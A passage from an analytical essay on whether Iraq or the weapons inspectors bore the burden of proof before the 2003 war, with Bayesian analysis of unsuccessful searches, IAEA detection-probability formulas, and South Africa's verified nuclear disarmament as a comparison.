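2. It had lied about them so often that its word alone was worth little.
3. It controlled the sites, the records and the witnesses, so inspectors were unlikely to find what it chose to hide.
4. The cost of missing a real weapon could be catastrophic.

The conclusion was that if doubt remained, other governments should treat Iraq as a state that had not disarmed.

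The legal duty is the easiest premise to establish, since Resolution 1441 demanded a complete declaration. An incomplete declaration would violate that duty, but a government could submit one even if it had nothing dangerous to declare.

Iraq's record of lying was also well documented. Wolfowitz pointed out that it had revised its nuclear declaration four times within 14 months of first submitting it in April 1991. Iraq also denied making the nerve agent VX, then admitted to making 200 liters, and then falsely denied having put it into weapons. This record is a good reason to disregard any Iraqi statement that nothing else supports, but a weaker reason to disregard an IAEA finding that relied on water samples, foreign suppliers and the inspectors' own examination of machines. The nuclear lies that Wolfowitz listed were also more than ten years old.

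The strongest premise of the US argument is that Iraq controlled the evidence. Rumsfeld said that inspectors had succeeded in the past by talking to defectors and other knowledgeable people, not by "peeking under every rock". Only the Iraqi government could open its archives and assure its scientists that they could speak safely. Wolfowitz cited David Kay, a former chief inspector, who thought that it should not take months or years to confirm that a country had disarmed voluntarily. It makes sense to require evidence from whoever can most easily produce it, at least if the evidence still exists.

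The comparison with an audit does not fully support Wolfowitz's case, however. An auditor who cannot reconcile the books refuses to approve them, but this does not prove theft, since someone may have spent the money legitimately and lost the receipts. Under the Council's resolutions, a refusal to approve Iraq's account was enough to keep sanctions in place. An invasion needed further justification, and the administration cited the danger of wrongly concluding that Iraq had disarmed.

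On the day of the press conference, Rumsfeld (2002) had told NATO's defense ministers in a slide presentation that "absolute proof cannot be precondition for action". Wolfowitz quoted President Bush's warning that to assume Iraq's good faith was "to bet the lives of millions", and added that the danger would be much greater in five or ten years. The general principle is sound, because a government should tolerate less doubt about a nuclear weapon than about a stolen truck. But the principle does not establish how much doubt there is, and it applies to wrongly concluding that a state has weapons as well as to wrongly concluding that it has none. Although he said that Bush fully understood the dangers of war, Wolfowitz never considered the consequences of invading a country that turned out to have no such weapons.

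### The Nuclear Control Institute's version

The Nuclear Control Institute, which had objected to the IAEA's shift to monitoring, had made much the same argument years earlier and applied it to nuclear weapons in far more detail. Its president, Paul Leventhal, and its research director, Steven Dolley, deserved to be taken seriously, because in 1990 Leventhal had warned that Iraq could be within weeks of a bomb if it diverted reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. The IAEA dismissed the possibility, but in 1995 it emerged that Iraq had begun a crash program to divert the fuel and build a bomb.

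In March 2000 Leventhal told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the IAEA "apparently believes that the burden of proof is on the inspectors". He said that UNSCOM had refused to accept without evidence that Iraq had destroyed its missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. The IAEA asked for missing nuclear items several times, acknowledged that Iraq had not produced them, and then reported that Iraq's *known* nuclear assets were gone. Leventhal wanted the agency to draw up a complete inventory of every bomb component, design and model that it had reason to believe existed but could not account for, and he wanted the Council to keep the nuclear file open until Iraq had produced or explained every item. He also asked Blix, the new head of UNMOVIC, to promise not to treat "the absence of evidence" as "evidence of absence", two years before Rumsfeld used the phrase at NATO.

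Dolley had compiled a list of unresolved nuclear issues in May 1998. The table pairs some of its main entries with Iraq's answers, as the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, another American research group, summarized them that December.

| Missing item | Iraq's answer |
|---|---|
| Drawings of the weapon design at its latest stage | Could not explain why they were missing |
| Centrifuge documents, including most of 170 technical reports from a German supplier | It had secretly destroyed them |
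| Equipment of the main weapon-design team | It had handed over everything it could find |
| Details of a foreigner's offer to help the program | Inspectors should ask an Iraqi living abroad, who proved a dead end |
| Any record of a decision to abandon the program | It could find none |

Dolley also listed a missing neutron source that might have helped to trigger a bomb, and more than three tons of uranium. But his entries vary greatly in importance. In several, he noted only that the public did not know whether the IAEA had done something, such as translating all the documents found after Hussein Kamel's defection. In another, he complained that Iraq had passed no criminal law against violating UN resolutions.

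The most serious gap concerned parts for the bomb. Iraq had admitted making explosive lenses, the shaped charges that compress the core, as well as test firing systems and dummy uranium cores. The only bomb parts the inspectors had received were a few crude neutron initiators, which start the chain reaction. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, said the missing parts "can't evaporate" and that Iraq was probably still protecting them, though he conceded that they might no longer exist. The IAEA later received an Iraqi progress report from January 1991, which suggested that work on the lenses was less advanced than the agency had thought. Leventhal replied that the report might be a forgery, since the agency admitted that its forensic tests were inconclusive.

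In August 1998 Scott Ritter resigned from UNSCOM and told the Senate that, according to sensitive information, Iraq had the parts for three bombs and lacked only the fissile material. In October ElBaradei told the Council that there was no indication that Iraq "has assembled nuclear weapons with or without fissile cores". His statement did not fully address Ritter's claim, which was about parts that Iraq could assemble.

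Dolley concluded in February 1998 that it was "prudent to assume" that Iraq had "a small, well-concealed nuclear weapons program". Four months earlier, the IAEA had also used the words "prudent to assume", but only about Iraq having developed the *capability* to design and make a basic bomb. Iraq's own documents supported the IAEA's assumption well, and it was a sensible basis for planning inspections. Missing drawings and parts are some evidence for Dolley's assumption too, but a program also needs people working on it, and he had little evidence that anyone still was.

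### ElBaradei's reply

On 24 June 1998 Leventhal and Dolley wrote to ElBaradei and asked the IAEA to resolve five points in its next report:

- Iraq had surrendered none of the weapon components it was known to have made.
- It had never handed over its bomb design.
- The agency had stopped pursuing a report that Iraq had built a full-scale model of the bomb.
- Iraq had continued to buy technology abroad and receive outside help after the Gulf War.
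- It had provided no proof that it had ordered an end to the program.

They added that the agency should not take Iraq at its word, even when it had no immediate evidence to the contrary.

ElBaradei replied the next day that the IAEA did not take any state "at its word", because "verification is based on evidence and not upon trust". He also corrected Leventhal and Dolley's belief that the agency had found Iraq's latest declaration to be "full, final and complete". Those words were part of the document's title, and the agency had reported only that Iraq had finished the "purely editorial task" of combining its earlier versions and corrections. ElBaradei then quoted the 1997 passage in which the agency declined to give absolute assurances.

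He declined to discuss the five points, except to say that some were "work in progress" and that the head of his Iraq team would raise them in Baghdad the following week. His letter defended the agency's methods well but did not answer the question about the burden of proof. Leventhal and Dolley wanted to know what would happen if Iraq never produced the missing items. The IAEA's practice suggests that it would keep asking, report the gap, and rely on monitoring to catch any attempt to use what was missing. To the Nuclear Control Institute, this meant that Iraq could wait out the inspectors' questions.

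### Agreement about the burden

On 28 January 2003, the day after his report to the Council, ElBaradei told CNN that "the burden of proof is really in the Iraqi court". According to the IAEA's summary of the interview, he said that because the Council had declared Iraq in material breach, the Iraqis "have to prove their innocence" and should go out of their way to do so. In February, according to UN News (2003), he told the Council that it required a high degree of assurance because of Iraq's secret weapons program and past record of cooperation.

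Wolfowitz could have agreed with all of this. ElBaradei disagreed with him about what to do while Iraq had still not proved that it had disarmed. He wanted several more months of inspections and continued pressure from a united Security Council, and thought it was "worth trying one more time" before anyone considered war. He also said the chemical and biological files were more "problematic" than the nuclear one because they had many more open questions.

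Blix took a similar view of Iraq's duty. In his speech to the Council on 14 February, printed in *Blix Reports to U.N. Security Council on Iraqi Inspections* (2003), he acknowledged that Iraq might not find it easy to provide evidence in every case, but said that "it is not the task of the inspectors to find it". The administration and both chief inspectors therefore agreed that inspectors were not detectives.

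### What "unaccounted for" means

In the same speech, Blix gave the main reply to the American case. Judging by an Iraqi document, about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were "unaccounted for". Blix told the Council that it would be wrong to infer from this that Iraq still had the agent, though he did not exclude the possibility. He said Iraq should either hand over the agent for destruction or present credible evidence that it did not exist.

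Inspectors calculate such a figure by taking the amount that Iraq made or imported and subtracting whatever they can confirm that it used up or destroyed. The remainder may include a hidden stockpile, but it also includes anything that Iraq destroyed without keeping good records, and any errors in the original figures. Iraq said that it had destroyed chemical weapons material in the summer of 1991 without UN supervision. Blix's experts doubted that they could measure what Iraq had poured into the ground so long ago. Two days before he spoke, Iraq had sent him the names of 83 people who, it said, had taken part. Interviews with them might have shown whether Iraq's account was credible, but were unlikely to establish exact quantities.

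American officials often treated weapons and materials that Iraq had not accounted for as a stockpile it still held. The White House wrote that Iraq had failed to account for at least 2,160 kilograms of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply, and that this was enough to produce 26,000 liters of anthrax, among other agents. That claim described what Iraq could have made. The unnamed official in the US Department of State's *White House Publication "What Does Disarmament Look Like?"* (2003), a press briefing on the day of Wolfowitz's speech, was less careful. He said that inspectors had found 12 chemical munitions and Iraq had come up with four more, "leaving 29,984 unaccounted for". To Iraq's claim that it had lost some growth media, he replied, "I don't believe that you lose weapons of mass destruction." When a journalist later asked whether all this would justify war, he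 said that the United States could not let Iraq "continue to possess" such weapons.

His best argument for this step was Iraq's behavior. If Iraq had no gun, he asked, why was it going to such lengths to defeat the inspectors? The question was reasonable, but some of the behavior was in dispute. The White House had accused Iraq's liaison office of tipping off sites before inspections, but Blix told the Council that his teams had never seen convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance they were coming. The inspectors had also followed intelligence to places where they found ordinary munitions and nothing prohibited. Iraq was evidently moving conventional arms around the country, so a convoy leaving a depot was not necessarily hiding anything. Wolfowitz had quoted Kay on how easy it was to recognize voluntary disarmament. After the invasion, Kay led the American search for six months and,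 according to the Acronym Institute, testified that he found no substantive evidence of stockpiles.

Nuclear records can also list material as missing when it is still on site, as happened with the uranium stuck inside the equipment at Al Jesira. Even so, the IAEA saw no key nuclear disarmament issue left to resolve by December 1998. In its January 2003 report to the Council (available on ReliefWeb), it added that Iraq had made major progress on weapon design before the program ended but still faced "significant hurdles" to completing its first device.

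Leventhal would have objected that the IAEA had closed these issues without obtaining the missing items, because it had decided that they no longer mattered much. This objection has some merit. In November 1997 the agency told the Council that Iraq's incomplete account of its foreign purchasing after the war was "not a matter of major significance". But the administration did not use his list. Wolfowitz mentioned unaccounted-for "nuclear-related items" without naming any. When the White House listed the gaps in Iraq's declaration, it gave quantities for anthrax, VX and artillery shells, but included only one sentence on nuclear weapons: "The Declaration ignores efforts to procure uranium from abroad." Six weeks later the IAEA told the Council that the documents describing one such effort, in Niger, were not authentic.

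## The probabilistic position: how much an unsuccessful search should change belief

A third position, common among statisticians and philosophers of science, holds that an empty search is evidence that there is nothing to find, and that the strength of this evidence depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there had been something. On this view, finding nothing after taking a warehouse apart is stronger evidence than finding nothing after a glance inside, whereas Rumsfeld's slogan applies equally to both.

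### When the slogan fails

The philosopher Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, applied this view to the weapons inspections in Iraq. He argues that when somebody looks for a sign and does not find it ("absence of evidence"), the result lowers the probability that the thing exists ("evidence of absence") if three conditions hold. The observer must not already be certain whether the thing exists, the sign must be more likely to turn up if it exists than if it does not, and the observer must take account of everything else they know. For example, finding no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin counts against a recent visit by a bear, unless the observer is staying there with a friend who always covers up bear tracks.

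Stephens considered his conditions plausible for Iraq and concluded that the slogan was false there. (He mistakenly thought Rumsfeld's remark was about the inspections.) But the Bush administration argued that Iraq was like the friend in the cabin. Even so, an empty search would provide no evidence of absence only if Iraq could cover all its tracks. If it could cover only most of them, the empty search was still some evidence, though Stephens acknowledges that his approach does not settle how much.

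One way to measure how much an unsuccessful search should change belief is a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true by its probability if the other is true. Elliott Sober (2009) uses this ratio in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, where his main example is the fossil record. Finding a fossil intermediate between two species supports the theory that they share an ancestor, so looking for one and not finding it must count against the theory. It counts very little, though, because few animals fossilize and people dig up few of the fossils.

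Brewer (2024), in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that scientists who study the distant past rely on missing evidence even when they did not strongly expect to find any. Brewer thinks they are justified because the gap gives them a reason to investigate related hypotheses. This may well describe how they work, but it challenges only the view that missing evidence counts when a find was highly expected and not otherwise. On Sober's measure, an empty search that had a small chance of success is still evidence, though weak.

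In medicine, the slogan is a useful warning because the searches are often poor. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of a statistically significant result if a worthwhile difference existed, and by the usual convention it had about the same chance if there was no difference at all. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. But that result was about 95% likely in either case, so doctors should not have changed their minds because of it.

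### The formula

Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that a state has a secret program. Let $D$ be the probability that the search finds the program if there is one. For simplicity, assume the search never raises a false alarm.

An empty search can then come about in two ways. Either the state has a program and the inspectors missed it, which has probability $p(1-D)$, or it has no program, which has probability $1-p$. The probability that a program exists, given that the inspectors found nothing, is the share of the missed programs in this total:

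$$P(\text{program} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-D)}{p(1-D) + 1 - p}$$

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, applied to a failed search. The starting probability $p$ is called the prior.

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the formula and are not estimates for Iraq. If 500 of 1,000 states have secret programs and a search has a detection probability of 0.8, inspectors will find 400 programs and miss 100. They will also find nothing in the 500 states without programs. Of the 600 states where they find nothing, 100 have a program, so an unsuccessful search lowers the probability that a state has a program from 0.5 to about 0.17. If 900 of the 1,000 states had programs, the same inspectors would miss 180 and find nothing in the 100 states without programs. The probability would then fall from 0.9 to only about 0.64.

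The calculation is easier with odds, because an empty search multiplies the odds of a program by $1-D$. A prior of 0.9 is odds of 9:1, and multiplying by 0.2 gives 1.8:1. Lowering the probability from 0.9 to 0.05 requires the odds to fall from 9:1 to 1:19, a factor of 171. The search may therefore miss only one program in 171, so $D$ must be about 0.994. From a prior of 0.5, a $D$ of about 0.95 is enough.

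| Detection probability | After a prior of 10% | After a prior of 50% | After a prior of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 80% | 2% | 17% | 64% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

Rumsfeld's slogan is exactly right only when $D$ is zero. But the table also shows why a good search may not reassure someone who was already very suspicious. When ElBaradei spoke in September 2002 of "even a 90% level of assurance", he could have meant a 90% chance of finding a program if one existed or a 90% probability that there was none. These are very different. With a prior of 0.9, an unsuccessful search that had a 90% chance of finding a program still leaves a 47% probability that one exists.

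If a search can raise a false alarm, with probability $F$ when there is no program, an empty search multiplies the odds by $(1-D)/(1-F)$ instead. In the bleeding trial both $D$ and $F$ were about 5%, so the odds did not change. In Iraq the IAEA investigated suspicious leads before it reported, so $F$ is the chance that a state with no program would still have looked suspicious after those investigations.

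### Two honest readings of one report

Suppose two governments read the same report that inspectors found no nuclear weapons program, and agree that the search had an 80% chance of finding one if it existed. The first government's estimate of the probability of a program falls from 10% to 2%, and the second's falls from 90% to 64%. Both have correctly cut their odds by a factor of five, but the first may regard the matter as closed while the second still thinks a program more likely than not.

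They can also start from the same prior and disagree about the search. At a prior of 50%, a government that puts the detection probability at 95% ends at 5%, and one that puts it at 20% ends at 44%. In 2003 governments disagreed about both the prior and the search. Iraq's history of lying was mainly an argument for a high prior. When Wolfowitz called a hunt for hidden weapons "a fool's errand", he was arguing for a low detection probability. Separating these arguments would have helped, because different evidence bears on each. For example, a test of how well inspectors find concealed equipment could settle a dispute about $D$, but not one about whether Iraq was likely to have rebuilt its program.

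American intelligence analysts once tried a method that separates the strength of new evidence from the existing odds. According to *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, an article published by the CIA, the participants judged only how strongly each new piece of evidence favored one hypothesis over another, and a computer stored and updated the odds. The article concedes that there is "no escaping some starting estimate".

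A starting estimate is hard to check against a single outcome. The economist Wolf, in *Absent Weapons Don't Imply Faulty Intelligence*, argues that if the odds were about five to one that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, finding none would hardly show that the estimate was bad. At those odds an analyst should be wrong one time in six. Repeated misses on unrelated questions would be stronger evidence of bad estimates, since the chance of being wrong three times running is only 1 in 216. Wolf is right about an estimate made before a search, but his argument does not justify keeping to it afterwards, because an empty search with a $D$ of 0.8 turns odds of five to one into even odds.

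### Where the IAEA can calculate a detection probability

For declared nuclear material, the IAEA sets $D$ in advance through its sampling formula. With $d$ now standing for the number of falsified items, this is

$$n = N\,(1 - \beta^{1/d})$$

where $\beta = 1 - D$. The reasoning behind it is short. If inspectors pick $n$ of the $N$ items in a store at random, each falsified item has a chance of $1 - n/N$ of escaping. All $d$ of them escape with a probability of roughly $(1 - n/N)^d$. Setting this equal to $\beta$ and solving for $n$ gives the formula.

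With 100 items, 10 of them falsified, and a required detection probability of 90%, the formula gives 20.6, so the inspectors check 21. The formula is an approximation, as Krieger and Burr note in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. It treats the falsified items' chances of escaping the sample as independent, whereas each escape makes the next slightly less likely. The exact calculation shows that 20 checks would be enough.

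Inspectors set $d$ at the smallest number of items that would yield enough material for a bomb. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist 2017), a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of a power reactor with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. For uranium of this kind, the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as 75 kg of uranium-235, the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. A thief would have to replace at least 15 assemblies with dummies to get that much. The inspectors need to test only five assemblies to have a 50% chance of catching this.

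The IAEA generally aims for a 90% chance of detection for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and accepts 50% for uranium that would need further enrichment. These targets are policy choices. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency's advisers proposed its numerical detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements.

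### Why there is no such figure for undeclared sites

Inspectors cannot sample hidden sites in this way because they have no list of them. Listner, Canty and colleagues explain in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities* that people long considered the calculation impossible for this reason. A hidden plant could be anywhere in the country, and signs of illicit imports could be anywhere in the world. Inspectors also don't know in advance which signs would reveal a plant.

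They suggest four ways of getting a number anyway and are frank about the weaknesses of each:

- Assume that a full set of measures works as well against hidden plants as against theft from declared ones, which gives a detection probability of 90%. It is almost impossible to check whether this is true.
- List the signs that each activity would produce, with their probabilities, and apply Bayes' rule. This requires a prior for every state. The IAEA would have to give all states the same one to avoid discriminating between them, which "hardly reflects reality".
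- Count how often inspectors have caught or missed violations in the past. There are few cases to count.
- Estimate the chance of an error at each stage of the agency's analysis, from planning to reporting, and combine them. Somebody still has to supply the individual estimates.

The historical count also omits any violation that nobody discovered, which makes past performance look better than it was.

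The IAEA seems to have settled for measuring its effort. Arno (2022) reports in *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* that, judging by the agency's presentations, its targets for undeclared activities would specify how often it carries out particular analyses and site visits. Such targets are easy to verify, but the agency could meet them even if it visited the wrong places.

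The formula shows how much the result depends on $D$, even when $D$ is unknown. Someone who initially put the probability of a program at 50%, and who believes the search had between a 50% and a 95% chance of finding one if it existed, should lower that probability to between 5% and 33%. This range is wide, but it excludes both near-certainty that a program exists and complete confidence that it does not.

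### A hider who reacts to the search

A government can plan around the inspectors. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes how the IAEA allows for this in its work on declared material. A government could empty a few containers, which a random sample may well miss, or take a little from many, which makes the shortfall in each one hard to measure. The agency calculates its chance of detection for a range of such options and reports the lowest.

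The thief can also combine different kinds of material. In an invented but realistic enrichment plant with 1,800 cylinders of uranium, the thief's best plan was to take about a fifth of the required amount from the depleted uranium and the rest from the enriched uranium. The inspectors would have had only an 11.2% chance of detecting the theft.

Nobody can list every way a government could hide a program across a whole country and pick out the one hardest to detect. The government can also respond during the search, as Iraq did in 1991 when it drove its separators out of the back of a base. The IAEA's glossary of concealment methods includes borrowing nuclear material from another facility for the duration of an inspection. Inspectors who visit two stores on different days may then count the same material twice. An estimate of $D$ should therefore reflect how likely inspectors were to find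 a program whose owners knew the inspectors' methods. Their success rate against items that nobody was trying to move would overstate $D$.

But a reaction to the search is not always bad for the inspectors, because the government may decide that a program is not worth the risk. Listner and colleagues treat the matter as a game between the state and the inspectors. Let $g$ be what the state gains if it builds a bomb undetected and $c$ what it loses if it is caught. Leaving aside false alarms, the state does better to comply when

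$$D > \frac{g}{g + c}$$

If a government would lose three times as much by getting caught as it would gain by succeeding, a detection probability above 25% is enough to deter it from starting a weapons program. A mediocre search may therefore make a program less likely to exist, even though finding nothing is only weak evidence that there is none. This depends on the government having something to lose. If it expects to be invaded whatever it does, inspections will not deter it.

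### Checks that fail together

Many weak checks can together give a high probability of detection if they are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the others more likely to fail. Five independent checks, each with a 40% chance of detecting a program, have a combined chance of $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92%. If each of the 237 inspections in Iraq had an independent 2% chance of exposing a program, their combined chance would have been more than 99%.

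That figure would be worthless, because the inspections were not independent. Every inspection would have missed a workshop that appeared in no satellite picture, tip or old record, and for the same reason. Interviews have a similar weakness. If scientists are afraid of their government and nine of them have concealed something, a tenth is unlikely to reveal it.

In the example of the five checks, suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that the state has a method of concealment that defeats every check, and that otherwise each check works half the time. Each check still has a 40% chance of finding a program, but the chance that at least one of the five finds it falls from 92% to 78%, and no number of further checks can raise it above 80%. For someone who started out 90% sure that there was a program, five checks that find nothing lower the probability to 67%, compared with 41% if the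 checks were independent.

The IAEA's glossary makes the same distinction for measurements. Repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error, such as that from a scale that always reads too high. The remedy is to use methods that fail for different reasons. A water sample can reveal something a frightened scientist would hide, and a foreign supplier's sales records can help even if inspectors chose the wrong building. Once a search has covered the obvious sites, a new kind of check is usually worth more than repeating earlier visits.

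### A program with several detectable parts

A nuclear weapons program has several parts, and inspectors need to find only one of them. An acquisition path, in the IAEA's terminology, is a sequence of steps by which a state could obtain material for a bomb. A state could, for example, divert spent reactor fuel, reprocess it in secret, and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. If inspectors had independent chances of 50%, 40% and 30% of detecting these steps, they would miss all three with a probability of $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.7$, or 21%. They would therefore have a 79% chance of detecting at least one step, much higher than their chance of detecting any particular step.

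An empty search for nuclear facilities should generally count for more than one for biological weapons, because nuclear facilities are harder to hide. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, pointed out in its study of the prewar intelligence on Iraq that nuclear facilities tend to be large and expensive, need extensive imports, and are very difficult to disguise as commercial plants.

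Two things weaken the argument. The steps may not be independent, since a government that is good at hiding a reprocessing plant is probably good at hiding a metal workshop too. The government can also choose a path with fewer steps, such as smuggling in highly enriched uranium, which would avoid the steps inspectors are most likely to detect.

A single probability that Iraq "had a program" would therefore have obscured large differences between possible activities. Suppose a large enrichment plant and a small group designing a weapon on paper each have a prior probability of 50%, and a search has a 95% chance of finding the plant but only a 30% chance of finding the group. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to about 5% for the plant but only to 41% for the group. The IAEA's wording in 2003 was likewise more tentative about weapon design than about enrichment.

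### Beliefs that no search could change

Under Bayes' rule, a prior probability of exactly 1 that a state has a weapons program stays at 1 after an empty search, however good the search, as long as it could have missed the program. Few people would admit to such a prior, but treating every empty search as proof that the program was hidden better than expected has the same effect.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* discusses a 1942 argument by Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign that they were organizing something larger. The lack of sabotage should have made Warren less suspicious, because it was more likely if there was no secret network than if there was one, even though such a network might have held back for a while.

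Counting both a find and an unsuccessful search as evidence of a program is an arithmetic mistake. Before a search, the probability of a program must equal the average of its values after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. With a prior of 0.5 and a $D$ of 0.8, there is a 40% chance of a find, which would raise the probability to 1, and a 60% chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to one in six. The average is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = 0.5$. If a find would make someone more confident that a program exists, finding nothing must make them less confident.

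An empty search can make a well-hidden program slightly more likely, even though it lowers the overall probability of a program. Rumsfeld was therefore partly right when he suggested in January 2003 that an empty search points to concealment. Suppose there is a 50% chance of no program, a 25% chance of a badly hidden one that inspectors would find 90% of the time, and a 25% chance of a well-hidden one that they would find 20% of the time. After an empty search, the probability of a badly hidden program falls from 25% to 3%, while the probability of a well-hidden one rises from 25% to 28%. The total probability of a program falls from 50% to 31%.

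People can avoid fooling themselves by estimating $D$ before they know the result. A government that lowers its estimate from 80% to 10% after inspectors find nothing needs a reason other than that result, such as proof that someone was warning the sites. Wolfowitz was consistent, since he said in advance that the inspectors had little chance of finding a program. But if they had almost no chance, their failure to find one could not count as evidence of Iraqi concealment either, and the case for a program had to rest entirely on other evidence.

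## Could a state that had disarmed prove it?

Iraq's failure to prove that it had disarmed counts against it only if a government that really had disarmed could have given better proof. The White House's main example of such a government was South Africa, which built six nuclear bombs in secret, took them apart, and persuaded other countries that it had none left.

### What South Africa declared, and when

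President F. W. de Klerk gave a written order to dismantle South Africa's nuclear weapons on 26 February 1990. The country had six finished bombs and the uranium core of a seventh. Workers melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, finishing on 6 September 1991. By then South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 30 October it gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material and facilities.

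South Africa's inventory listed a large stock of highly enriched uranium but did not mention bombs. Stumpf (1995), who ran the Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, argues that South Africa had no duty to mention them because the Non-Proliferation Treaty applies only from the day a state joins. Officials also feared that an admission would bring confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

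For more than a year, inspectors checked South Africa's inventory without being told that the country had once had nuclear weapons. They could visit every place they asked to see, including Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. Their report, the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), describes a corrugated metal building there, which South African officials said was a store and workshop. The team found "no evidence" that anyone had tested nuclear devices at the site. This was literally true, but South Africa had dug two shafts there in the 1970s for an underground test. According to Stumpf, it put up a corrugated iron shed over one of them in 1987. This was very probably the building the inspectors visited.

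De Klerk revealed the program to parliament on 24 March 1993, when growing international scrutiny meant the government could no longer stay silent, according to South African History Online. He invited the IAEA to examine what was left. A week earlier he had ordered officials to destroy the program's documents, and they finished the day before his speech. The White House's later statement that South Africa had disclosed its program "fully and voluntarily" is a fair description only of what happened after the speech.

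### Two bombs' worth of uranium

The inspectors' hardest task was to check that South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into an enriched product and depleted waste, known as tails. Apart from small losses in the plant, all the uranium-235 that goes in must come out in one or the other:

$$U_{\text{high-enriched}} = U_{\text{feed}} - U_{\text{low-enriched}} - U_{\text{tails}}$$

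Each $U$ is a mass of uranium-235. Inspectors could calculate the right-hand side from the plant's records and compare it with the stock in storage.

The tails made this calculation very imprecise. The plant's managers thought this waste was nearly worthless and had never measured it accurately, yet there was so much of it that it contained more uranium-235 than the bomb material did. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, puts the tails at about 370,600 kg with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456%. The standard deviation of that average was 0.071 percentage points, or 263 kg of uranium-235 across all the tails. Two standard deviations, 526 kg, would have been enough for more than nine bombs on Cochran's assumptions about the weapon design.

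The stock was smaller than the calculation implied. South Africa did not publish the difference but said the 526 kg uncertainty was more than five times as large. Cochran inferred an accounting shortfall of 88 to 105 kg, about enough for two bombs.

A gap this small compared with the measurement error is no reason to suspect theft or concealment, but it doesn't rule them out either. Assuming normally distributed errors, a gap of this size was only about 7% more likely if South Africa had hidden that amount than if it had hidden nothing. The uranium balance therefore could not show whether two bombs' worth was missing.

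The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that the agency's team turned to other evidence. It examined many thousands of operating records, including those from periods when the plant was shut down, and studied technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the process. This reduced the discrepancy substantially, though the agency did not say how much remained. The team also used the operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, and the estimate was consistent with the declared stock. The work took 21 months. Cochran still wanted the tails measured properly, which South Africa had offered to do, and pointed out that a better measurement could increase the discrepancy as easily as reduce it.

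South Africa could pass this check partly by luck. Safeguards agreements require a state to keep its records for only five years, but many of the plant's records went back to the mid-1970s. The IAEA said in 1992 that they had "fortunately" survived.

### What remained of the weapons

The evidence about the bombs themselves was much less complete. The dismantling records for the deliverable bombs were short handwritten lists, and South Africa had kept none for its demonstration device or its experimental models. It also had no record of how much natural and depleted uranium the weapons program had received. Inspectors compared the numbers on surviving components with these lists and the logbooks from when the bombs were built, and found that they agreed.

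The team then recommended that South Africa destroy any remaining parts, photographs and drawings that revealed the design, and, after three months, the archive records too. This was sensible because the material could have helped someone else build a bomb. But a government that disarms responsibly will therefore destroy some of the best evidence that it disarmed.

Kelley (2023) concludes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analyzed it thoroughly. He is an American weapons engineer who investigated the South African bombs for the IAEA and was also an inspector in Iraq. He estimates that the weapons part of the South African investigation took about 30 person-days in the field, and the uranium part took hundreds more. Nuclear inspections in Iraq took about 3,000 person-days between 1991 and 1995.

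South Africa also refused to let the IAEA ask about the military systems that would have delivered the bombs. It would not let the agency investigate the program's foreign suppliers either, since this could have led to prosecutions for breaking sanctions. Kelley writes that these restrictions seemed reasonable at the time and did not prevent the agency from resolving the case. In Iraq, by contrast, the missing file on offers of foreign help stayed on the list of open questions for years. The IAEA had better reason to worry there, because Iraq's suppliers might have known of equipment it was still hiding.

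### How the IAEA worded its conclusions

The agency's conclusions about South Africa looked much like the ones it later reached about Iraq:

| Year | What the IAEA assessed | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | The inventory of material and facilities | "No evidence" that it was incomplete |
| 1993 | The amount of highly enriched uranium | "Reasonable to conclude" that the plant's possible output matched the declaration |
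| 1993 | Sensitive weapon components | "No indication to suggest" that any remained usable for weapons |
| 2010 | All nuclear material and activities | "No indication" of anything undeclared, so all material "remained in peaceful activities" |

The agency could measure the stock of highly enriched uranium and compare it with the production history, and it concluded that the two agreed. Its conclusion about weapon components was weaker, because it was only that a search had found nothing. In the IAEA's *Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation by the Minister*, a speech accepting a ploughshare made from part of a South African bomb, the agency's head said that the sentence stating this conclusion was "carefully drafted" because categorical statements were impossible in such work.

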